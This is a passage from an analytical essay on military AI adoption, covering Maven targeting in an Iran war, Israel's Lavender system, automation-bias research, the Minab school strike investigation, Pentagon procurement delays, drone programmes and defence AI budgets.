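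Usage figures confirm that staff relied heavily on the software. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use of Maven rose 89% month on month. Peak daily use of language models rose about 45-fold, at one point reaching 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text the models read and write). That is as much as 80,000 heavy civilian users, such as programmers, might use in a day at 250,000 tokens each. But staff also use these tools to summarise reports and build small applications, and the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the tokens were related to choosing targets.

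### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army uses a system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to suggest buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender to flag people as suspected militants. Sullivan writes that such tools raised the number of targets identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day, a 730-fold increase if taken literally.

Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, gave these figures in a 2023 interview, before the present war, when describing the eleven-day conflict of May 2021. He compared a peacetime year with a day of fighting, when an army looks much harder for targets and has fresh intelligence. He also said that Israel had attacked about half of the new targets. The rise was probably very large, but the figure of 730 does not measure how much the software added.

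Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours.

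According to the same officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90% belonged to Hamas. If the sample was representative, roughly 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly flagged. Nobody has published how many of them the army attacked, and the figure excludes bystanders. The officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

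The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom troops may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about wording, because a database that ranks people by suspicion would fit both descriptions. The more serious disagreement is over whether analysts examined targets independently in practice. Six insiders' accounts are more persuasive than one, but all six were anonymous, and only the army's records could show how long officers usually spent on each target.

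### How speed weakens a reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. Kane and Chaudhry think language models make it worse because their recommendations are fluent and include precise coordinates.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports a test of people's trust in AI advice during a simulated drone mission. Participants saw pictures of enemies and civilians, each for less than a second, then had to classify one of the pictures and decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with their choice at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in a majority of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. They were students and online volunteers who could not look at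 the picture again, so trained analysts with time to check should do better, although an analyst with only 20 seconds is closer to the participants' position.

People also stop looking for problems when they expect a machine to warn them. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka and colleagues, describes a flight-simulation experiment in which some participants had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, they responded correctly about 59% of the time. Participants without the aid, who had to watch the instruments themselves, responded correctly 97% of the time.

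A weak review does more harm when there are more proposed strikes to check. As an invented example, suppose a staff produces 100 proposals a day by hand, 10% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes, so two bad strikes get through. Now suppose software produces 1,000 proposals a day, only 5% of them wrong, but hurried reviewers catch just 40% of the mistakes, so 30 bad strikes get through. Both sides of the debate could cite this example, because the software halves the rate of bad proposals but the number of bad strikes rises fifteenfold.

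### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that it was walled off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 the school had its own website, Air Force Times reports. An American analyst noted changes at the site years before the strike. But the note went unread and the military's databases did not share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Defense Intelligence Agency, whose data CENTCOM used,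 had focused more on Iran's missiles than on its navy, The New York Times (2026) reports.

The original mistake behind the Iran school strike was human and predated Maven's language model. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* likewise blames people who worked from outdated information.

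In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave Bloomberg a fuller account of the Minab school strike, in which overreliance on AI was one factor (summarised in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*). Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing a target list from hours to minutes. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing showed its software was to blame.

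The old data described in the March account explains why the school was on the target list, and the overreliance described in the September account helps explain why nobody removed it. As in Skitka's experiment, people stopped checking for something they assumed the machine would catch. There is no public evidence that Claude or a vision model proposed the school as a target.

A better model might not have caught the mistake either. In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals gave several AI models satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025 in which the dividing wall was visible, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, the highest rate of any model, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Anthropic called the results unacceptable. The test was much simpler than real targeting, with no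 intelligence files or no-strike list, and Opus 5.5 did not exist in February. The results are evidence about whether such models can do the check that some CENTCOM staff expected of Maven, but not about the strike itself.

### The case for the software

Armies bombed the wrong buildings long before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had used outdated maps and databases, a failure similar to the one in Minab. Maven's supporters can argue that scattered data is the problem and that Maven is the remedy, since someone might have read the analyst's note if it had appeared on the same screen as the target.

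Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software does the gathering, analysts could in principle spend many times longer analysing each target. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but cites no error rates. Whether accuracy improves depends on how commanders use the time saved, and in February 2026 they seem to have used it to hit more targets sooner.

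Targeting software can also act as a brake by warning staff about outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's own target-development platform alerted staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. After the Minab school strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the feature told Bloomberg that it had already found some.

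Stanley argues that people and machines checking each other will make fewer mistakes than either would alone. He may be right, but testing his claim would require comparing error rates in similar campaigns with and without the software, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in Iran.

### Which brakes held

Humans still had to approve strikes, at least formally. Pentagon policy required people to select every target, and legal advice remained part of the process. No account of Minab says that a machine ordered the strike. In Gaza, too, the officers who criticised Lavender said a person authorised each attack. Anthropic's ban on using Claude for autonomous killing would therefore not have protected the school.

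The safeguards that failed in Minab were less visible. Staff skipped re-verifying old intelligence, and nobody reviewed the site from the teams that map where civilians live and work and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. The Pentagon had cut those teams, and staff cuts can weaken a safeguard even when no rule is waived. Nothing in the reporting connects the Barrier Removal Board to either failure.

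According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which left less time to finalise targets. Commanders also valued speed, since hitting Iran's forces quickly gave it less chance to recover, but a rival's AI did not create the rush. The case is therefore weak evidence that great-power competition removes institutional brakes. It better supports the claim that a government that can choose when to start a war may still leave its staff too little time to check the targets.

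Investigation and political oversight came afterwards and moved slowly. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM in April, according to Egypt Independent. In October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to hold back the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, a conclusion the White House dismissed.

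Secrecy makes it impossible to judge whether legal review and human approval worked in the other 13,000 cases, or in Gaza. The most useful figure would be the share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected, which neither the United States nor Israel seems to have published. A lawyer or commander who rejects one proposal in ten is acting as a real brake. A rejection rate of zero would be harder to interpret, because the review could be a formality or the list of targets could be excellent.

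## Slow procurement and military caution as counter-evidence

Maven had been spreading through American headquarters for nine years when the Iran war began, and many new weapons take longer than that to reach troops. The main reply to the argument from military competition rests on this slowness. Armed forces are large bureaucracies, and rivalry with China may change what their leaders say long before it changes what their units can use.

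The reply is persuasive even when the defense secretary is impatient. Budgeting favours programmes that are already funded, and testers want evidence of reliability, which only older systems have. An officer may lose his career if his new weapon kills his own soldiers, but nobody will blame him for never trying it. In his interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre adds that armed forces are conservative partly because they can't know what works until they fight a war, and he recalls that the cavalry had little enthusiasm for tanks. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that even Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has said the department historically deployed too little AI.

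If the reply is right, the argument's third premise, that defence bodies adopt AI before civilian users with comparable risks do, is false at least for a country at peace.

### From requirement to fielding

The Pentagon's most expensive weapons programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The average will probably rise, because several programmes have delayed their interim milestones without changing their delivery dates. The Military Times headline *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) is misleading, because 12 years is the length of the whole process, not the delay.

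A normal purchase depends on separate systems for requirements, money and contracts. Suppose an infantry brigade decides in spring 2026 that it needs a small drone with onboard AI, and nobody declares an emergency. The dates below are simplified for illustration.

1. Officers write a requirement that says what the drone must do, and headquarters staff compare it with the Army's other needs.
2. The Army puts the drone in its plan for fiscal year 2028. The president sends that budget to Congress in early 2027, and the money arrives on 1 October 2027 at the earliest. If Congress misses that date and extends the old budget, the Army generally can't start anything new.
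3. Companies bid for a contract, and a losing bidder may challenge the result.
4. The winner builds prototypes, and the Army tests them.
5. The Army buys the drone in quantity, trains operators and arranges repairs.

About eighteen months pass before anyone can spend the new money. But GAO objects mainly to the first step, where the requirement fixes the design years before soldiers use the product. Leading companies start with a basic version that customers find useful and then improve it in short cycles, but few of the weapon programmes GAO surveyed work this way.

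Congress funds research and mass purchase separately, which creates the prototype-to-production gap between steps 4 and 5. If the brigade's drone passes its tests in December 2027, the 2029 budget request will be almost finished, so the first money to buy the drone in quantity may not come until October 2029. The company would have a working product but no large order for 22 months, while its AI goes out of date. Officials can move some money between accounts, but only within limits set by Congress.

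Budget rules also encourage the Pentagon to commit money too early. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (June 2026), quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Can the Pentagon Buy Faster Before the Next War Arrives?*, found that the department has to secure long-range funding before it fully understands a programme. Offices then commit the money quickly to avoid losing it to another programme. The report gives the Army's augmented-reality headset as an example of the resulting waste.

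The Pentagon already has a faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition", which is supposed to produce a working prototype or equip troops within five years. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, and some had not reached the proof-of-concept stage. Seven of the eight current programmes that GAO examined still depend on immature technology. Other programmes have ended without producing anything troops could use. Military Times reports that Shelby Oakley, who directs GAO's work on weapons buying, said this was why "we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster".

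The Pentagon issued a new acquisition strategy in November 2025, and Congress rewrote parts of the law soon afterwards. On 3 December 2026, a second report titled *Weapon Systems Acquisition* found that the armed services' reform plans still fell short, partly because the services hesitated to let managers make trade-offs between related programmes.

These averages are weaker evidence about AI than they look, because GAO's 104 programmes are mostly ships, aircraft, missiles and satellites. A submarine would take years to build under any procurement rules. Cheap drones and AI software are a fairer test.

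### Replicator and Drone Dominance

The Pentagon's Replicator programme should have been an easy case for the argument that military competition bypasses institutional brakes, because it had a named rival, a powerful sponsor and a deadline. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to offset China's advantage in numbers. By January 2025 the programme's future was uncertain (Robertson 2025, *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*). When the deadline passed that August, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds.

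The Pentagon has since reorganised the work more than once. Replicator passed to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon combined with two other drone offices in July 2026. The Pentagon is now preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, but in December its planners were still setting deadlines to firm up the idea (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

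Drone Dominance, which Hegseth began with a memo in July 2025, has done better. It has $1.1 billion to buy small attack drones through a series of competitions called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly the companies' drones. The first Gauntlet led to orders for about 30,000 drones. In the second, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models, and all 11 models in the long-range test reached 15 km. Only 24% had reached 10 km in the first (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more drones from the winners.

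Deliveries lagged behind orders. In June the Pentagon said it had accepted the first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more drones, according to dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*. Component shortages then delayed deliveries from some winners of the first Drone Dominance Gauntlet, as Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. By mid-September the Army alone had fielded 10,000 drones and was fielding another 30,000, enough to supply every squad, according to MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones*. Some of these presumably came from other orders, since the total exceeds the first Gauntlet's.

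The programme's target has also shrunk. It first aimed for 340,000 drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Export hurdles and visa waits for Ukrainian companies* (2026), and now aims for more than 200,000 by 2027. Price may be part of the reason. The budget would have covered 340,000 drones only at about $3,200 each, and the initial target price was $5,000. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia and Ukraine each planned to make 7 million drones in 2026. At that rate, either country would make 200,000 in about ten days.

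The Pentagon delayed its competition for bomber drones from October to November because Ukrainian companies, about half of the 17 invited, were struggling with export controls, shipping and visas. In June, the Ukrainian company Stellarion had received its drones in Michigan on the morning it was due to compete, and its export chief had to find a rental truck to take them to the test site.

Operators may now be scarcer than drones. Colonel Gregory Merkl, the Army's drone director, said that the force could fly drones at platoon level but still had to qualify pilots in the squads, especially to fly under jamming. Trent Emeneker, a former Pentagon official, said that the Army and the Marine Corps each train "dozens" of operators a year and need thousands, according to Defense Daily's *Military Services Lag In Training Drone Operators, Former DIU Official Says*. The Pentagon's totals count drones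 in storage as fielded, even though a squad without trained operators can't do much with them.

Going from a memo to an order for 30,000 weapons in well under a year is very fast by Pentagon standards, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Although the Pentagon calls the planned fleet AI-enabled, the published results mostly concern range and rankings, so they don't show how much the drones can do without a pilot.

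### The 2026 pace-setting projects

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set up seven "pace-setting projects", which had until July to give their first demonstrations. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, lists them:

- Swarm Forge, which tests ways of fighting with AI
- Agent Network, for battle management
- Ender's Foundry, for simulation
- Project Grant, for deterrence
- Open Arsenal, which turns technical intelligence into new weapons
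- GenAI.mil, the chatbot website
- Enterprise Agents, for office work

Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the July deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. The second claim is a little too strong, because in late June the Pentagon publicly launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents to scan intelligence systems and give commanders a set of options within seconds. People keep the authority to choose targets. But according to the announcement, the system "will undergo" testing and evaluation, so the launch did not demonstrate a working system (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*).

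GenAI.mil launched in December 2025, before the strategy existed, so it is little evidence of whether the strategy worked. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not seem to have published results from any of the July demonstrations, though it may have held some in secret. If it held none, the projects closest to combat are late even though they have the secretary's attention and a board that can waive rules for them.

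### Where the caution comes from

Some military caution about automation protects people. Since at least the 1980s, armed forces have had air-defence systems with an automatic mode that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a human approving each shot. Scharre notes that they have rarely used this mode in combat. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Such accidents give commanders good reason to keep the automatic mode off until they need it.

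The risk of escalation is a second reason for military caution. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. KGB officers were judged on how much they reported, so they filled the system with worthless information. Even with honest reports, such a system would be hard to test. Engineers can test an image classifier on pictures of known objects, but they have no set of real surprise attacks to test a warning system on. Scharre expects armed forces to be very conservative about this use of AI, and he thinks they probably should be.

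Security approval affects nearly all software. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, writes that the services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software on their networks, while Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days. In the Army, approval for an office network doesn't cover a device in the field, which needs its own assessment. The Barrier Removal Board can help with individual cases, but Courtney objects that it acts only after a project gets stuck. He would prefer a standing certificate that every service accepts.

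Military data causes further delay. A model that the Navy trained on sonar recordings is no use to the Army without Army data, which may have different labels, formats and access rules. Pentagon guidance also sensibly requires testers to use data that the contractor did not train on, because a model can do well on familiar examples and fail on new ones. But if the Navy wants to adapt the Air Force's certified software for predicting engine faults to ships' turbines, its testers are not required even to read the Air Force's results. They start again, partly because the services disagree about what counts as enough evidence.

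Congress has also added brakes through the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days and a team to set standards for assessing models. Because these are statutory duties, no Pentagon board can waive them.

Military officials who want AI are often cautious about it too. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) reports that the Army is looking for AI agents that would respond to cyberattacks automatically, but that one official worried an enemy could attack the agents themselves. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's September instruction on software tells developers to use AI but to treat the code it writes as "unverified input", and that developers remain fully accountable for the result. This accountability works rather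 like civilian liability, because programmers who will be blamed for a fault have a reason to look for it.

### Adoption capacity and the value of judgment

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz offers a theory of why a state may badly want a technology and still adopt it slowly. He argues that adoption depends on the financial cost, which is lower when civilian industry already makes the technology, and on how far a force has to change its training, its careers and its idea of what it is for.

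Aircraft carriers required a navy to spend heavily on ships and reorganise itself around pilots, so few navies mastered them. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but required less reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet some long-established armed groups, such as the Provisional IRA, never took it up. Horowitz thinks organisations find a new method harder to adopt if they are old, define their main task narrowly or spend little on experiments.

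The theory predicts that AI will spread unevenly through the military. A chatbot subscription is cheap and lets an office carry on much as before, so it should spread quickly. A drone for every squad is also cheap, but it requires thousands of trained pilots. Fear of China can persuade Congress to provide the money, but it does much less to bring about the organisational changes. This fits the contrast between the more than $6 billion that the Pentagon says it put into unmanned systems over the past year and Emeneker's dozens of newly trained operators.

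*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, gives a different reason to expect people to remain the limiting factor. They treat AI as a tool that makes prediction easier. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a rocket launcher. A decision also requires data and judgment. Judgment means deciding which outcomes matter and how much, such as whether destroying the launcher is worth the danger to nearby houses. As prediction becomes easier, data and judgment become more valuable. An army whose software finds 300 possible launchers a day instead of 30 has ten times as many of these decisions to make.

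They argue that AI works best where the data are good and the goal is clear, as in much of logistics and maintenance. In war, both are often missing, because the enemy hides and changes its behaviour, and allies and politicians disagree about aims. If the goal is clear but the data are poor, an army risks automating too early. The enemy will also have more reason to corrupt the data and confuse the commanders that the software depends on.

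Goldfarb and Lindsay make a good argument for keeping skilled people in the loop, but it is a less reliable forecast of what armies will do, because an army can leave human judgment in short supply and make worse decisions. The staff who prepared the Iran strikes could make predictions with much less work than their predecessors, but nobody used the extra time to recheck the site at Minab.

### Access and use on GenAI.mil

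The website GenAI.mil shows how easily a count of users can exaggerate adoption. The Pentagon opened it to about three million civilian and military staff, and said early in 2026 that more than a million people had used it. That level of access is remarkable for a department that takes 12 years to deliver a weapon. But the figure is cumulative, so it includes people who signed in once and never came back.

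The Pentagon has publicised early totals of how many people have a GenAI.mil account much more than how many use it regularly or how much of their work has changed. Hypothetically, if a million of the department's three million staff each used the site for ten minutes a week, and all three million worked 40 hours, GenAI.mil would account for about 0.14% of the department's working time. A third of the staff could therefore use AI while the institution hardly changes. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point about American adults.

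Military users also have less choice than civilian ones. In *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*, Collins (2026) explains that the Pentagon has mandated the use of GenAI.mil. Hegseth's strategy also ties future funding for AI tools partly to how much people use them. Offices therefore have a reason to push up usage, a bit like the KGB officers who kept VRYAN supplied with reports.

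The department seems to know that giving people access was the easy part. Its GenAI.mil Task Force places technical experts in units, including the 82nd Airborne Division, to work the tools into their routines. This resembles the slow factory redesign that electricity required. The task force's stated aim is to streamline workflows, which suggests that people use GenAI.mil mostly for staff work. Drafting memos faster is a real use of AI, but it is hardly evidence that the Pentagon is taking risks that a bank would refuse.

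### Three answers to the sceptics

War can shorten procurement, most obviously in Ukraine, and it has begun to do so in the United States. The Air Force lost dozens of MQ-9 Reaper drones in the Iran war and now wants a cheaper replacement in large numbers much sooner than it had planned, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026). That replacement is still only planned, but the Pentagon has delivered more than 25,000 systems to Central Command in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. More than 24,000 of these were defences against drones, and only about 1,300 were attack drones. Faster wartime procurement supplies what troops urgently need, which may or may not be AI.

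The military can adopt software faster than hardware. The Air Force hopes to have 500 of its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside fighters, by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). A frontier model needs no production line, and the Pentagon replaced Claude within a year. This is the hardest point for the sceptics to answer, because the 12-year average doesn't apply to software. Courtney's three to six months for each approval does apply, and although that delay would be negligible for a weapon, it can be most of the time before a language model's next version appears. The armed forces may therefore end up permanently one model behind, a lag that is slow only by the technology industry's standards.

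A few eager units may also be enough to get around slow procurement. The Navy's Task Force 59, which began work in the Middle East in 2021, deliberately bypassed normal purchasing to deploy commercial robot boats, with AI to detect unusual activity. Kane and Chaudhry object that military advantage comes from using a technology widely, and fear that AI will stay in a handful of early-adopter offices. Courtney likewise finds that the Navy's tools don't transfer easily to the other services.

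Their objection is persuasive if the aim is to win a war against China, but it matters less for the claim that military AI escapes institutional brakes. Central Command is one headquarters among many, and it struck 13,000 targets in Iran with Maven's help. Those strikes would have been no safer if the other commands had ignored AI altogether. The Pentagon can be slow to adopt AI on average while a minority within it uses AI dangerously, and its most willing adopters include the people who choose targets.

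### Caution or inefficiency

Whether slow military procurement supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on its cause. They expect AI to spread slowly in high-stakes work largely because errors there are dangerous. A military programme that stops because its software failed a test fits this explanation. Their forecast may also come true if programmes stop because motors are out of stock, but such delays don't protect against dangerous errors.

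One rough way to tell caution from inefficiency is to ask whether the delay would disappear if the system were harmless. By that measure, much of the recent record is inefficiency. Missing components, late visas and a shortage of instructors would have delayed a camera drone too. So would a budget that funds a prototype and then makes its maker wait two years. The fast route's main fault is too little caution, since programmes enter it before their technology is ready. GAO also found that the Air Force chose to start producing a new B-52 radar after very little flight testing, in a programme already late and over budget.

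Staff cuts can make both problems worse, delaying systems and making their testing less thorough. Of 48 programmes that GAO assessed, 40 reported workforce problems and 37 had lost military, civilian or contract staff, according to MeriTalk's *GAO: DOD Weapons Acquisition Continues to Face Delays*. In the first half of 2025 the Pentagon approved more than 48,000 employees, 6.3% of its workforce, for a scheme that paid people to resign. The administration wanted to move quickly, but it removed some of the people who write contracts and run tests.

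The clearest cases of real caution are the automatic air defences that commanders leave switched off, the rule about independent test data and the human review of safety-critical code, each of which is tied to a particular danger. Security approval is only partly caution, because the first assessment of a model may find a serious weakness, while the third, on another service's network, mostly repeats the earlier work.

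Better evidence could settle some of this. If the Pentagon published how long each frontier model took to reach its classified networks, and most took about 30 days, the sceptics would have to give up much of their case on software. If approvals still took six months after a year of waivers, Hegseth's strategy would seem to have had little practical effect. For drones, the useful measure is how many trained crews can fly them under jamming at the end of 2027, rather than how many drones the Pentagon has ordered. For GenAI.mil, it is weekly hours of use, preferably in offices that don't require staff to use it.

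Outsiders could not use any of those figures to tell caution from inefficiency. They would need to know why projects stopped, and especially how often a tester or commander refused a system that was otherwise ready. Annett and Giordano warn that competition can make institutions less willing to evaluate AI thoroughly. If they are right, refusals should become rarer as competition grows, even while parts shortages and budget delays keep procurement as slow on average as before.

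## Whether military demand speeds up AI capability or only its use

An army could put a chatbot in every headquarters and guidance software on every drone without making the best AI models any better. Frontier models improve when their developers have more computing power, better data or better training methods, and a customer who uses a finished model supplies none of these directly. Heavy use can even slow research a little, because a chip running a model for an officer can't train the next one at the same time.

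Forecasters who expect advanced AI soon also treat its use and capability separately. The AI Futures Project expects capability to grow fastest through the labs' own use of AI, and does not claim that soldiers' use would have the same effect. If military demand speeds up AI as a whole, it must act less directly, through money, a guaranteed market, political support or battlefield data.

### The 2025 contracts and private investment

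In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $800 million together. That maximum is about 0.11% of the $725 billion or so that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest in 2026, which was up 77% on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

Even 0.11% probably overstates the Pentagon's contribution. The $800 million is the most that the Pentagon may order, and it can spend much less. Anthropic's contract was for two years. If the others were too, the yearly figure would be about 0.055% even if the Pentagon spent the full amount.

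The comparison is rough because Google is the only company on both lists, some of the $725 billion presumably pays for things other than AI, and a contract is income rather than investment. It still shows that these contracts could have paid for only a tiny part of the computing power behind frontier models, but not how much any one lab depends on the Pentagon.

The Pentagon can influence more money than it spends. In its dispute with the department, Anthropic feared losing revenue worth many times its contract, partly because the dispute alarmed civilian customers. But customers who leave one lab can buy from another, so this pressure probably has more effect on which company grows than on how fast AI improves.

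### What the defence budgets would buy

The Pentagon's budget requests contain much larger sums, but most of what people call AI spending is for machines. The fiscal year 2026 request included $13.4 billion that CDO Magazine (2025) described as a record investment in AI and autonomy. About $12 billion of it was for drones, ground vehicles, ships and underwater craft, according to Breaking Defense. Only $1.2 billion was for autonomy software and other technology that helps these machines work together, according to a defence official in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. The money was also spread across 348 budget lines (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*), so it was not a single AI programme.

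The Pentagon asked for far more for fiscal year 2027. The drone figure below is from Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), and the other figures are from Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*.

| Request for fiscal year 2027 | Amount | What it would mainly pay for |
|---|---|---|
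| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $54.6 billion | Drones and other unmanned systems |
| "Sovereign AI arsenal" | $46 billion, over several years | Government-owned computing power |
| AI integration | $6.8 billion | Adding available AI to military systems and office work |
| Maven and the Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion | Targeting and command software |
| AI research and development | $2.2 billion | New AI methods for military and business use |

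The drone request covers more than research, although the Pentagon asked for it as research and development money. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of it covers all unmanned efforts, including procurement, operations, training and maintenance. The group had received only $225.9 million the year before. Adding technology to counter drones brings the total to $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

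The $2.2 billion for AI research is about 0.3% of the four firms' planned investment. Research money can matter more than its size suggests if it pays for work that companies neglect. The interpretability programme in the White House's AI Action Plan might be an example, since a better understanding of how models work could also help developers improve them. But $2.2 billion is far too little to compete with the labs at training large models.

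### The AI arsenal

The planned AI arsenal is the only AI item in the table large enough to noticeably affect the supply of computing power. The Pentagon wants to replace scattered clusters with secure data centres at several sites, filled with its own chips and supercomputers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. DefenseScoop puts the 2027 plan at $29.5 billion, while Greenberg Traurig and MeriTalk give $46 billion, perhaps because the larger figure covers more years or more projects. If the Pentagon spent all $46 billion in one year, that would be about 6% of the four firms' planned investment.

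The money may never arrive, because much of it depends on a one-off budget bill separate from the Department of War's regular funding. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $350 billion that the department wanted from that bill, including $102.5 billion for next-generation technology and autonomy. According to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*, "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure" would get $4.2 billion from the bill and nothing from the regular budget. The drone group would get only $1 billion from the regular budget.

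Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said in June 2026 that another such bill was "not an option" (Smith, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, 2026). The House's defence policy bill also left out the $350 billion (MeriTalk, *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*). A Senate spending bill would move nearly $69 billion of it into regular funding, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* emphasises munitions and missile defence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that without the extra money he would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect cheap autonomous ones. Those cuts would preserve spending on drones but not necessarily on data centres.

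Even if Congress pays for the arsenal, the government might use it mostly to run existing models on secret data. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the new infrastructure would support the growth and deployment of AI across the federal government. To train a frontier model there, the Pentagon would also need researchers, or a lab willing to do the work in Pentagon buildings.

The effect on the labs would depend on chip supply. If chipmakers can't expand production quickly, every chip in a secret government data center is one that a lab can't buy, and the military's purchases might slow capability growth. If chipmakers can expand, the Pentagon's order adds to the world's computing power, though not necessarily to the computing power available for training.

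War can also take money from AI. Lackey (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the armed forces buy most of their command software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and that the Iran war drained those accounts. In June the White House requested another $67.1 billion for defence, but set aside nothing specifically for the AI software that Trump had just told agencies to adopt. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey discloses that his company, Onebrief, sells such software and would benefit from the funding he recommends. His account is still plausible, and it means that the war increased the use of AI while making it harder to pay for.

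### The first buyer of integrated circuits

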